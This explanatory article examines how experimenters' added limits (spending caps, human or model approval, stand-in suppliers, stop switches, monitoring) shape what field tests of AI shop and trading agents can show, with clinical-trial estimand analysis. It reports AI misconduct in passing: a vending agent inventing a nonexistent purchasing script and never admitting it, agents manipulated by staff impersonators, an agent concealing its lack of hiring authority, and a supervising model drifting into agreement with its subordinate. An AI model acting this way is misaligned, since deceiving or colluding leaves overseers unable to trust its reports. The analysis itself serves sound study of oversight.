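# How experimenters' added safety limits change what field tests of AI agents can show

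## What limits do experimenters add when they test AI agents in the real world?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as email, a web browser or a payment card, over many steps. Since 2025 a few companies and charities have put agents in charge of shops, a café and trading accounts to find out what they do when the money and the people are real. To protect people, these experimenters cap what an agent can spend, have a person approve its purchases, or keep a way to switch it off. The experiment then measures the agent and these limits together, so readers have to work out how much of a good or bad outcome came from each.

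### Agents, benchmarks and field tests

The software that carries out an AI agent's instructions is a natural place for experimenters to add limits, because the model can act only through it. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes this setup in the AI Village, a project in which the charity AI Digest gives more than 15 agents their own computers and a shared group chat. The model receives a prompt that describes its situation and tools and includes its own notes and the most recent events. It replies in a set format that names one tool and how to use it, such as clicking at given coordinates, typing text or sending a message. An ordinary program on a server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and sends the model a new prompt for its next action.

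Much of the evidence about AI agents comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score, and from simulations, which run longer but in an invented world. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how well AI can run businesses, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages an imaginary vending machine company. The conference site AI Engineer describes the second version as a simulated year of business with supplier negotiations and disruptions. The model is scored on its final bank balance.

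In a field test, the agent acts on real people, money or services. Anthropic's *Project Vend* was presented as the logical next step after Vending-Bench. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Finance shows most clearly what field tests add. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, point out that agent benchmarks usually leave out lasting exposure of real capital, fees on every trade, other participants reacting to the same market, and irreversible payments. Their company, DX Research Group, had earlier simulated a market with 36,651 agents and about two million trades, but they do not count it as evidence of reliable trading because the currency was worth nothing. They then ran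 DX Terminal Pro, in which 3,505 agents traded real ether, a cryptocurrency, for 21 days.

Field tests are informative in large part because an agent's actions can have irreversible effects, which is also why few experimenters are willing to run them without safeguards.

### Four kinds of added limit

An added limit is a safety restriction that experimenters impose but the agent's ordinary operator might not. Four kinds are common, and they act at different points between an agent's decision and its effect.

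A spending cap limits what the agent can spend or lose, per purchase or in total. The agent can still choose a purchase and send the order, but the payment fails if it exceeds the cap. Andon Labs set a cap at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that it opened in April 2026 with an agent named Luna as manager. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, says in NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* that the agent has full financial autonomy up to about $100,000. The lab's café in Stockholm, which is run by an agent named Mona and went live on 18 April 2026 according to Business Today (2026), draws on a starting budget. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported the remaining balance a few weeks later. DX Terminal Pro had finer controls. Its software enforced a maximum size for each trade, adjustable from 5% to 100%, and a limit on slippage, the gap between the price an order expects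 and the price it gets. It also blocked any token that was not on an approved list.

With an approval step, a person or another model must agree before an action takes effect. Approval comes earlier than a cap, and the agent has to wait for an answer. It also involves judgement, so two reviewers may treat the same request differently. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines that agents ran in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, says that a person still carries out the final step of every purchase. At Andon Market, the lab's staff approve only significant purchases. In the AI Village, an agent must submit the recipient and content for approval before it contacts a stranger or posts on a website meant for people. The operators agree only if the message should provide substantial value to the person who gets it. Agents need no approval to reply to people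 who wrote first or to message AIs outside the Village.

A stand-in is a sandboxed account, or a supplier or customer provided by the experimenters, used in place of the real one. As far as the agent can tell, its action goes through. In Project Vend, for example, the agent's email tool could not send real email, and its messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler. The snacks, payments and customers were real, though the customers all worked for Anthropic. A single field test can therefore combine real sales with a simulated wholesaler.

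The last kind of limit is the stop switch, which is any way for a person to pause, reset or end an agent's run. It interrupts the cycle of prompts and replies rather than a particular action, so it can prevent the agent's next decision but cannot recall an email already sent. The AI Village's operators can pause the whole Village. In DX Terminal Pro, each account's owner could pause the agent, withdraw funds it had not yet put into tokens, or order an emergency sale.

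A stop switch is useful only if somebody notices when to use it. Andon Labs therefore reads its vending agents' Slack messages by hand and also runs "oversight agents", other models that check short, overlapping windows of messages for obvious misbehaviour and report it as it happens. Those windows are too short to show whether an agent is telling the truth about something that happened last week, so the lab also occasionally gives the exported history to a reasoning model. This monitoring limits the agents only when a person acts on it.

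### Why experimenters add them

The most obvious reason for these limits is to prevent harm to people who never agreed to take part and have no way to opt out. The AI Village added its approval step after the operators saw agents overestimate the value of their messages to recipients, or fail to consider it at all. The software developer Simon Willison made a similar complaint about the Stockholm café, whose agent had sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its own ordering mistakes and had sent the police a permit application with a sketch of a street it had never seen. Willison (2026) argues that experimenters should keep a person in the loop for any outbound action that affects others.

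Experimenters also limit agents for legal reasons, sometimes because they have no choice. A person signed the three-year lease on Andon Market because an agent cannot sign a document in front of a notary, and people also opened the shop's bank account. Another legal question is who answers for a bad decision. In August 2026, when the shop's agent recommended dismissing a worker, people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Petersson said that the lab would step in over an illegal or unethical decision. The Next Web observes that liability becomes a hard question only when nobody takes responsibility for the agent.

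Experimenters also need to protect workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the people the agent hired at Andon Market, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. This is reasonable, but it means the test can't show whether the agent would manage the shop's cash so badly that staff went unpaid.

Experimenters also add limits where money is at risk. The vending agents worked in offices full of people who enjoyed trying to trick them, and Andon Labs says it cannot find every security flaw before deployment. It plans to keep a person in the loop for high-stakes actions until it is sure the models and its own controls can withstand such attempts. In DX Terminal Pro, the money at risk belonged to the users, so the software let an agent swap tokens but not withdraw funds or change its owner's settings. Some restrictions that look like safety measures probably exist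 only because of budgets. The AI Village runs for four hours each weekday and costs around $10,000 a month, and its operators would like to run it for longer.

Andon Labs does not expect its limits to last. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" and gives the company's aim as organisations that run without them. blooloop quotes the lab as saying that its guarantees to staff will become "intractable" as the work continues. So the lab is most interested in how the same agent would do the same task in the same surroundings without the added limits, a case it has mostly not tested.

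### What the agent knows, and what any business faces

Experimenters tell agents about some limits but not others. In Project Vend, the agent was told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, but not that its wholesaler was Andon Labs. In the vending machine network, Andon Labs gives agents a place for private notes and tells them that no one else can see the notes, but it reads them. AI Village agents know about the approval step because they have to ask for approval themselves. A limit that an agent knows about can change what it tries to do, whereas an undisclosed limit changes only what happens after it tries, at least until the agent finds out. Anthropic concedes that parts of the Project Vend setup were somewhat deceptive and that the agent discovered some of them, including that it was talking to people over Slack, although its instructions said email.

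Barton and colleagues are careful to separate whether an agent knows about a limit from whether anything enforces it. Their users could adjust trade size with a slider, which changed the text of the prompt, so the model could in principle give it too little weight. The maximum trade size was enforced outside the model, so a trade that exceeded it could not settle, whatever the model concluded. The AI Village's approval step is closer to the slider because, according to Binksmith's description, it relies on agents following it. When the operators turn down a request, the system prompts the agent not to send the message, but the agent still has its own Gmail account.

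An agent's own account of its limits is weak evidence of what it was told or what would have stopped it. Luna, the Andon Market agent, wrote in the post *On Running a Real Business* that it could "technically" fire employees, but when a dismissal came, people had the final say. Luna also told NBC News by email that it had signed the lease. Researchers have to read the prompt and the code to learn what an agent's limits were.

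Many constraints on these agents come from their surroundings, not from the experimenters. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the Stockholm agent's first tasks included registering a food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. Anyone opening a café there would face much the same requirements, and the agent would still face them if the experimenters added no limits.

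An added limit is sometimes hard to distinguish from an ordinary business constraint. Observer describes the $100,000 at Andon Market as money the founders provided, along with a corporate card, to start the business, while Petersson calls the same figure a cap. Every new shop has finite capital, and many owners would want to review a large order before a new manager placed it. Whether such a restriction counts as added depends on which ordinary operator is used for comparison, and a study should name that operator.

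The table sets out six field tests with the main limits that their operators or reporters describe.

| Test | Operator | Dates | Task | Main limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs | About a month, spring 2025 | Run an office shop at a profit | Stand-in wholesaler and email | Anthropic |
| AI Village | AI Digest | From 1 April 2025 | Pursue a new goal most weeks | Approval before contacting strangers; pause | Binksmith |
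| Office vending machines | Andon Labs | Reported August 2025 | Run seven machines | A person completes purchases; monitoring | Andon Labs |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | From April 2026, three years planned | Run a shop at a profit | $100,000 cap; approval of significant purchases | NBC News |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs | From 18 April 2026 | Run a café at a profit | Starting budget | Daily Sabah |
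| DX Terminal Pro | DX Research Group | 21 days, reported 2026 | Trade 12 tokens with users' ether | Trade-size cap; slippage limit; token list; pause | Barton and colleagues |

### The agent or the limit?

A limit binds when it blocks, delays or alters something that the agent would otherwise have done. This happened in the vending machine network when pranksters copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, but only because a person had to make the final purchase. The result therefore depends on whether one counts attempted actions, meaning what the agent tried to do, or completed actions, meaning what took effect after the limits had applied. Counting only completed actions would show no loss on laptops and miss the agent's willingness to sell them at that price.

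That case is easy to interpret because the log records the attempt. It is harder to interpret a log that contains no such attempt. Suppose an agent runs a shop for a year with a cap on its account, a person reviewing its large orders and a lab guaranteeing the wages, and it never runs up a ruinous debt or leaves anyone unpaid. It might have done just as well without these limits. It might also never have had the chance to do worse, or it might have held back requests that it expected a person to refuse. The shop's accounts would look the same in each case, so we couldn't tell from them whether the agent or the limits prevented harm.

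## What quantity does a test with added limits measure?

Every run of an agent has two possible outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome with the experimenters' added limits, and Y(0) is the outcome with the same agent, task and surroundings but without those limits. A test with added limits records only Y(1). If a study is about large losses, each Y equals 1 when the run ends in a large loss and 0 when it doesn't. The limits prevented a loss if Y(0) is 1 and Y(1) is 0.

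The economist Charles Manski treats an outcome like Y(0) as missing data that nobody can collect. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he explains that a larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because every new observation is also missing such an outcome.

Simulations can avoid this problem. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied simulated customer-service agents whose actions a second model sometimes reviewed before they took effect. They defined the value of a review policy as the average outcome when the policy applies throughout a run, and its gain as that value minus the value of never reviewing. They could estimate both averages directly by running the agent hundreds of times under each policy. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office that they could restore to its exact state before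 any given action, then let the agent continue from that point with and without an intervention.

A real shop can't be restored to an earlier state, so experimenters can't run the agent both with and without limits from the same starting point. If they are also unwilling to run it without limits at all, they have no second group of runs to average. Their test gives the average of Y(1), the outcome with limits, and any conclusion about Y(0), the outcome without them, depends on assumptions.

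### Choosing the quantity before the test

Clinical trials have the same difficulty, because some patients stop taking the drug and others get an extra medicine when the first one isn't working. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes shared guidelines for drug regulators, many of which now apply its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually known as E9(R1).

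An estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate. ICH distinguishes it from the estimator, which is the method of calculation, and from the estimate, which is the resulting number. Researchers are supposed to define the estimand before designing the trial, so that they don't answer whichever question their data happen to suit.

An estimand has four main parts: the treatment, the population, the variable and a summary across the population. In an agent test, the treatment is the agent together with its limits. Anthropic points out that an agent's behaviour depends on the surrounding software, the tools and the environment as well as the model. The population is a set of runs, such as weeks in small city shops. The variable might be a large loss, and the researchers must say whether they mean attempted or completed losses. The summary could be the share of weeks with such a loss.

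Researchers also have to decide how to count what ICH calls intercurrent events. These happen after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean, or whether there is anything to measure. A refused approval, a blocked payment and a use of the stop switch all qualify.

*The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) discusses a trial of the asthma drug dupilumab in which patients on placebo might receive rescue treatment more often than patients on the drug. The trial could then make the drug and the placebo look more alike than they really are. The same could happen in a test of two AI models that run identical shops under the same stop switch. If the operators step in more often for the worse model, the two shops' accounts may look much the same.

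### Five ways to count a stopped week

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab collects 200 agent-weeks, each with one agent running one shop for one week. An operator uses the stop switch in 30 of the weeks, each time early enough to prevent a large loss. Of the other 170 weeks, 5 end in a large loss. The result of the test depends heavily on the estimand, the quantity the test is meant to estimate. ICH describes five strategies for handling intercurrent events, such as these stops, and each corresponds to a different question about the agent.

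| ICH strategy | Question about the agent | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How often does a week end in a large loss when an operator has a stop switch? | 5 of 200, or 2.5% |
| Composite variable | How often does a week end in a large loss or a stop? | 35 of 200, or 17.5% |
| While on treatment | How often do large losses occur while the agent is running? | 5 in about 185 agent-weeks of running, if stops come midweek on average, or 2.7 per 100 |
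| Principal stratum | How often do weeks that run to the end without a stop produce a large loss? | 5 of 170, or 2.9% |
| Hypothetical | How often would a week end in a large loss without the switch? | Between 2.5% and 17.5% |

The treatment policy strategy counts the stop as part of the treatment, so it gives the average of Y(1). It needs the fewest assumptions, but the lab has to keep following the shop after a stop, because payment for the stock the agent ordered on Monday is still due. If the lab stops recording when the agent is stopped, that week's final outcome is missing.

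The composite strategy counts a stop as a failure. This makes sense for an owner who bought an agent to avoid supervising it, but the result then depends on how readily the operator stops the agent as well as on the agent itself. An operator who stopped it in 60 weeks instead of 30, without preventing any more losses, would raise the failure rate from 17.5% to 32.5%.

The while-on-treatment strategy uses only data from before the stop. That is reasonable for a measure like rude emails per day, but it works badly for losses that build up. If the bills arrive on Friday, for example, a stop on Wednesday removes the riskiest days from the record. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, arguing that this strategy is a rule for handling data and leaves the quantity of interest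 undefined.

The principal stratum here is the group of weeks that would finish without a stop even though the operator has a switch. Many people would calculate its loss rate unintentionally by dropping the stopped weeks and dividing 5 by 170, which gives 2.9%. An owner can't choose to run the agent only in those weeks, because nobody can tell on Monday morning which weeks belong to the group. Hernán and colleagues make the same criticism of principal strata in medicine. Kahan and colleagues add that a drug could look good among the few patients who tolerate it while causing severe side effects in most of those who take it.

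The hypothetical strategy is the one that concerns Y(0). ICH's example resembles a safety limit. Doctors must make rescue medicine available for ethical reasons, and researchers want to know how patients would have done without it. Kahan and colleagues say researchers must specify how the event would have been avoided. For the shop, "without the switch" could mean that nobody is watching, that the operator watches but has promised not to step in, or that the owner reads a report once a week. These arrangements might produce quite different losses, especially if the agent's inputs reveal which one applies.

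### From 2.5% to 17.5%

The hypothetical rate has a known part and an unknown part. Let u be the share of the 30 stopped weeks that would have ended in a large loss if nobody had stopped them. Then:

rate without the switch = (170/200 × 5/170) + (30/200 × u) = 2.5% + (15% × u)

The rate is 2.5% if none of the stopped weeks would have ended badly (u = 0) and 17.5% if all of them would have (u = 1). Manski's work covers bounds of this kind, whose width always equals the share of missing outcomes, here 15 percentage points.

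Running the test for longer does not narrow the range, which would still be 2.5% to 17.5% with 2,000 agent-weeks in the same proportions. A longer test would reduce sampling error, which is also large here. With only 5 losses, a 95% confidence interval for the loss rate among finished weeks runs from about 1% to 7%. Manski separates these two kinds of uncertainty because only sampling error shrinks as the data grow.

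Using the naive 2.9% as the rate without the switch assumes that the stopped weeks would have gone like the finished ones. That might be true if power cuts or software updates caused the stops, but it is hard to believe if the operator stopped the agent because the week was going badly. ICH says the equivalent assumption about patients who discontinue treatment is often implausible, and wants trials to record when and why such events happen. A lab that logged the reason for each stop could at least separate power cuts from emergencies.

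Many researchers dislike ranges this wide. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers and gave them up as too conservative. The book also says that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero, as they do here. The switch lowered the rate of large losses by between 0 and 15 points, so these data can't show that it prevented even one. The lab may well be sure that it did, but the lab would then be relying on something other than the count of losses.

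A lab can also make assumptions that fall between the worst case and the naive rate. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes "bounded-variation" assumptions, which limit how far the missing average can be from the observed one. If the lab could defend the claim that between 10% and 50% of the stopped weeks would have ended in a large loss, the range would narrow to between 4% and 10%. Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible.

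Canale and Soulis provide some evidence of how large u might be. Five AI supervisors watched 87 simulated runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success, and could replace one action in each. They intervened in nearly all the failing runs, but each also intervened in 1 to 8 of the 25 that were going to succeed. A stop is therefore weak proof that disaster was coming, and weaker still when disasters are rare. Suppose that 10 of 200 weeks are heading for a large loss, and that a supervisor catches all 10 but also stops 12% of the others, the study's median false-alarm rate. It would make about 33 stops, about 23 of them unnecessary, so u would be about 30%.

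This is only a rough guide to a real shop. The supervisors were models, the work was simulated, and Canale and Soulis had kept only runs that usually ended the same way when repeated from an early point. Chance also affected the outcomes, since 27.7% of continuations succeeded when they restarted failed runs from a random step with the agent's own original action. So u is probably better understood as an average probability of loss than as a count of weeks that were certain to go wrong.

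### When a test records no losses

Now suppose that none of the 170 finished weeks ended in a large loss. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a formula, often called the rule of three, to surgeons who report operations without complications. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

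If the chance of a large loss in any week is p, the chance of n independent weeks without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule comes from setting this equal to 5% and solving for p, which gives roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 170 weeks, the upper limit on p is about 1.8%.

This limit applies only to weeks that finished under the switch, when the operator saw no reason to step in. Across all 200 weeks, the rate without the switch could be anywhere from 0% to 15%, before accounting for sampling error. A lab that reported a risk "below 1.8%" for an unsupervised agent could be understating it by a factor of eight.

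The rule also assumes that the weeks are independent. If 10 agents each ran for 17 weeks, with their own notes and regular customers, each agent's weeks would tend to resemble each other. A bad habit might appear every week in one agent and never in another. The test would then provide less information than 170 separate shops, and the true upper limit would be higher.

### The assumption behind the range

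The range of 2.5% to 17.5% is based on the assumption that the limit changes nothing until it is triggered. In the notation above, Y(0) equals Y(1) in every week that ran to the end. The 170 finished weeks then had the same outcomes they would have had without the switch, and only the outcomes of the 30 stopped weeks are unknown.

This assumption supplies nearly all of the information in the range. Manski's general bound for a treatment is as wide as the share of subjects who did not receive it. No week in the example ran without the switch, so the data alone leave a range of 0% to 100%.

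The assumption can fail if the agent knows about the limit. If its instructions mention that a person will step in before anything serious happens, it may place a larger order than it would have risked alone, or a smaller one to avoid being stopped. In either case, the week can finish without anyone touching the switch and still differ from a week with no switch. How strongly current models react to being watched is an empirical question, and they may not react at all.

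An agent can also learn from being stopped. Suppose the operator stops it in the third week after a reckless order, and it records this in its notes. In the fourth week it reads the notes and orders cautiously. Its behavior that week then counts as evidence about an agent without a switch, even though the switch helped cause that behavior.

Keeping the limit secret does not fully solve the problem. A stop in the third week also leaves money in the account that the agent would otherwise have lost, so the fourth week starts with a higher balance whether or not the agent knows why. Sawarni and colleagues handle such effects by treating the whole run as one observation. They let everything later in a run depend on earlier interventions, including the number of further chances to intervene, and assume only that separate runs don't affect each other. In a field test, this might reduce 200 agent-weeks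 to only a handful of observations.

Researchers can at least check how much a partial failure of the assumption would matter. Suppose that up to 10% of the finished weeks, or 17 of them, might have ended differently without the switch. The rate of large losses would be as low as 0% if none of the 5 recorded losses had happened and none of the stopped weeks would have ended in one. It would be as high as 26%, or 52 of 200 weeks, if 17 more finished weeks and all 30 stopped weeks had ended in large losses, in addition to the 5 recorded.

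### Which way the result can be wrong

The best-known worry is that limits hide harm, as they did with the $5 MacBooks, but limits can also make an agent look less able. An agent that waits until Monday for permission to restock may lose a weekend's sales, and its owner may blame the model. There is some evidence that agents in ordinary use do less than they could. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the whole explanation and that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. Users may also have been trying more ambitious tasks, so this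 evidence is suggestive at best.

An approval step can cause the opposite error, because a good reviewer improves the agent's work. In the experiments of Sawarni and colleagues, the reviewer could replace a proposed action with a better one. They tested an agent powered by the small model GPT-5 nano under nine policies, each of which sent one type of action to the reviewer. All nine had a positive estimated effect on the agent's success rate. A field test with such a reviewer would measure some of the reviewer's skill as if it were the agent's. The effect may be smaller for stronger agents, which these experiments did not include.

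Finally, a limit can itself cause harm. In one of Canale and Soulis's runs, a model trying to repair a failure changed the amount of a refund. With the agent's original refund, 3 of 5 continuations succeeded, and with the changed refund none did. Five continuations is a very small sample, and the live supervisors did no measurable harm on average when they interrupted runs that were going well. But an interruption can do more harm in a real shop than in a simulation. If an operator freezes the agent halfway through a delivery, the supplier may go unpaid and cancel the contract. In that case Y(1) is 1 and Y(0) is 0, and the limited test makes the unlimited agent look more dangerous than it is.

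One limit can produce several of these errors in the same test. A spending cap may prevent a ruinous order in March and a very profitable one in April. So it isn't safe to treat results from tests with added limits as cautious estimates, or to correct them all in the same direction.

### Deployed agents have limits too

One objection is that most agents in ordinary use have limits, so perhaps Y(1) is the outcome that matters and Y(0) is of little practical interest. Anthropic looked at nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) from its business customers. It found that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to continue: testers can't list every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might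 take, so somebody has to supervise it while it works.

Hernán and colleagues' view of medicine also supports the reply. They argue that researchers should compare strategies that people would really follow. A realistic strategy for a drug includes stopping if the side effects are serious, and a patient who stops for that reason has followed the strategy. Running an agent and stopping it if it is about to lose a lot of money is also a realistic strategy, so an owner who plans to do exactly that should use the 2.5%.

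The reply is right for that owner, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. Kahan and colleagues say the treatment policy strategy reflects ordinary practice only if the same interruptions happen there. The limits in the test and the deployment therefore have to bind in roughly the same situations, not merely exist in both.

Agents in ordinary use often won't have the same limits as agents in a test. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that a "human in the loop" might approve a plan, confirm a payment, watch the agent work or investigate after something has gone wrong. A person who approves only a general plan can't catch a wrong figure in one of its steps. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, uses sandboxes and lists of permitted commands so that its automatic reviewer examines only a small share of actions. That involves much less human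 control than a test in which lab staff complete every purchase by hand.

Limits in ordinary use also change over time. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had run 750 sessions. The experienced users still supervised it, interrupting in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, but they had moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in afterwards. That is a different limit and would catch different mistakes. People were also involved in 67% of tool calls on complex tasks, compared with 87% on simple ones, and running a shop for a year is presumably closer to a complex task.

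Anthropic's figures are weak evidence about shops in any case. They cover one company's models, Claude did the classifying, and almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Because the figures count tool calls, an agent that takes thousands of small steps affects them far more than one that makes a single large purchase.

A test can also have too few limits. ICH warns that a trial becomes less representative if it prevents interruptions that would normally occur. If any sensible owner would check a $20,000 order, a test in which nobody checks it represents a shop that hardly anyone would run. So Y(0) also depends on which ordinary operator the study specifies.

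Which outcome matters depends on the decision. An owner deciding whether to install the agent, with an operator and a stop switch, needs the average of Y(1). An owner who already has the agent and is deciding whether to keep paying the operator needs the difference between the two averages. In the example, that difference is between 0 and 15 percentage points, so the operator could be preventing anywhere from none to 30 large losses in 200 weeks.

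## How does human approval change the results?

An approval step can affect every purchase an agent makes, including the good ones, whereas a stop switch matters only when somebody uses it. In the second phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic described in December 2025, an agent called Claudius ran the office shop. It could browse suppliers' websites and compare prices, but it couldn't pay. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that Claudius would always check with a person before buying anything.

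### One purchase, from proposal to feedback

A customer might ask Claudius for an engraved tungsten cube. The agent finds a supplier, quotes a price and perhaps sends the customer a payment link. It then proposes the purchase to a person, waits, learns the decision and continues. Each of these stages can change the shop's results.

Asking for approval gives researchers a record of the action the agent proposed, even if nobody approves it. But the reviewer may know only what the agent chooses to include. An agent running on GPT-5 in one of Andon Labs' office vending machines invented part of the approval process. It told staff that a script filled an Amazon cart, confirmed the delivery address and stopped at the last button, so that a person only had to click, but no such script existed. When a member of the lab pressed for details, the agent gave a name for the tool and a list of its inputs.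 When threatened with a shutdown, it promised to stop using the script but never admitted that it had made it up. A reviewer who believed the agent might have skipped checks, such as confirming the address, because the script had supposedly done them.

Waiting for a human can also change how an agent behaves. Staff at Andon Labs paid refunds by hand, and once they were slow to respond while customers were asking for their money. The agent running that shop, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, began writing in its private reasoning about a "NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE CRISIS". In one entry, it complained of waiting more than 30 minutes for an answer. It produced many entries like these, along with many useless notes and tasks.

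An agent that could issue refunds itself would probably have refunded the customers and continued working, though it might have refunded a few who didn't deserve it. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would handle refunds. It does show that the model copes poorly with being blocked, which is a real weakness because suppliers and banks can also be slow to reply. Andon Labs adds that agents in this state can stop using their tools efficiently, so waiting for one approval may also disrupt work that doesn't need approval.

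A human reviewer decides whether an action the agent attempts is completed. A customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million asked one of the lab's agents, which ran a vending machine business, to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote an email asking a partnership programme at MIT about licensing terms, but a reviewer rejected it before it was sent. A reviewer also rejected the $5 MacBooks.

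The attempted email is better evidence than the attempted MacBook order of what would have happened without a reviewer. The email only had to be sent, so it would almost certainly have gone out. The MacBook order also required the business to have enough money to buy laptops at full price before reselling them for $5, and a vending agent with a small balance could have afforded very few. Counting every attempt as a completed action would therefore exaggerate the harm the reviewer prevented.

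Finally, the agent learns what the person decided, and often what the person thinks. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal, or asking whether a plan was feasible, worked well against a stream of exploitative customer requests. One agent had launched a "Happy Hour" that priced everything at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. After somebody questioned the finances, the agent wrote to the lab for guidance, estimating that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 for $40 in revenue. It eventually cancelled the orders. A researcher who looked only at the cancellations might conclude that the agent had corrected itself without help.

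An agent may follow advice of this kind only briefly. In the first phase of Project Vend, an employee asked Claudius, the agent, why it offered a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Anthropic reports that Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

### Promises that needed no payment

A check on purchases does not cover everything a shop can do. An engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius whether it would contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Claudius's supervising agent responded enthusiastically and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The customer would buy the onions in January, and whoever had gained from the change in price would pay the other the difference.

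Neither agent saw a problem, but another member of staff was reading the conversation and happened to know that an obscure US law, the Onion Futures Act of 1958, bans such contracts. The supervising agent cancelled the plan after this colleague pointed out the ban. Under the proposed terms, the shop would have owed nothing until January, so the person who checked purchases might not have seen the deal until after the agents had made it.

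Claudius ran into similar trouble when it responded to shoplifting. It tried to hire the employee who had reported the thefts to work as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that its manager would have had to approve the job anyway, which it had not mentioned while negotiating the wage.

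Colleagues who were customers of the shop corrected the manager's legal mistakes for free, which few shops' customers would do. They were not part of any formal approval step, but they affected the recorded results in the same way, and a report that described only the test's official limits would leave them out.

### What Project Vend's profits and losses describe

Claudius lost money in the first phase. It got an offer of $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, but said only that it would keep the request in mind. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Andon Labs was playing the wholesaler at the time, so people handled that order, and they let it through. They evidently weren't screening purchases for profit, so the loss is good evidence of the agent's own commercial judgement.

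In the second phase, Anthropic moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and the business expanded to New York and London. The shop largely stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin, but it still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

We can't tell from this improvement what approval contributed, because the agent dealt with its suppliers through people in both phases. Much else changed between the phases. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of its customers and collect money before ordering. It also had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. The customers also grew tired of haggling.

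Anthropic says the agents still needed a great deal of human support, partly to stock the shelves and to get them out of awkward situations with customers. In its own safety report from August 2025, the lab says none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from staff, across seven machines with just over $14,000 in total sales. The two accounts probably overlap, since the email to MIT came from "Vendings and Stuff", the name Claudius gave its business. They shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

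The shops would have made no meaningful profit without staff either, provided that staff never made a shop less profitable by intervening. That assumption failed in the refund crisis, when the lab's slowness made things worse. But the mistakes that staff helped to undo were much larger than the harm their delays caused. During the Happy Hour, the agent sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. That credit alone was worth more than three times the whole network's sales. The conclusion about profit therefore seems safe for those agents, which ran on models from 2025 and faced customers who tried much harder to cheat them than most shoppers would.

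### When the approver is another model

The supervising agent in the onion case was Seymour Cash, which Anthropic introduced in the second phase as Claudius's chief executive. Its creators wanted to stop Claudius giving discounts and free goods. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders say they strongly prompted Seymour Cash to put profit first. In one message, it told Claudius that nothing should sell at a margin below 50% and that all financial decisions required its approval, so this approval step was run by a model rather than a person.

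After the CEO arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. The CEO also turned down more than a hundred requests to treat a customer leniently, but it granted about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals and a refusal rate of roughly 11%.

The founders say that Seymour Cash, the CEO, began as a strict manager, but Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation and Cash would agree to an exception. After enough messages, the two usually held the same view. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, guesses that both were helpful assistants "deep down" and that long conversations between them brought this out. Anthropic's explanation is that they had the same underlying model and so shared many blind spots.

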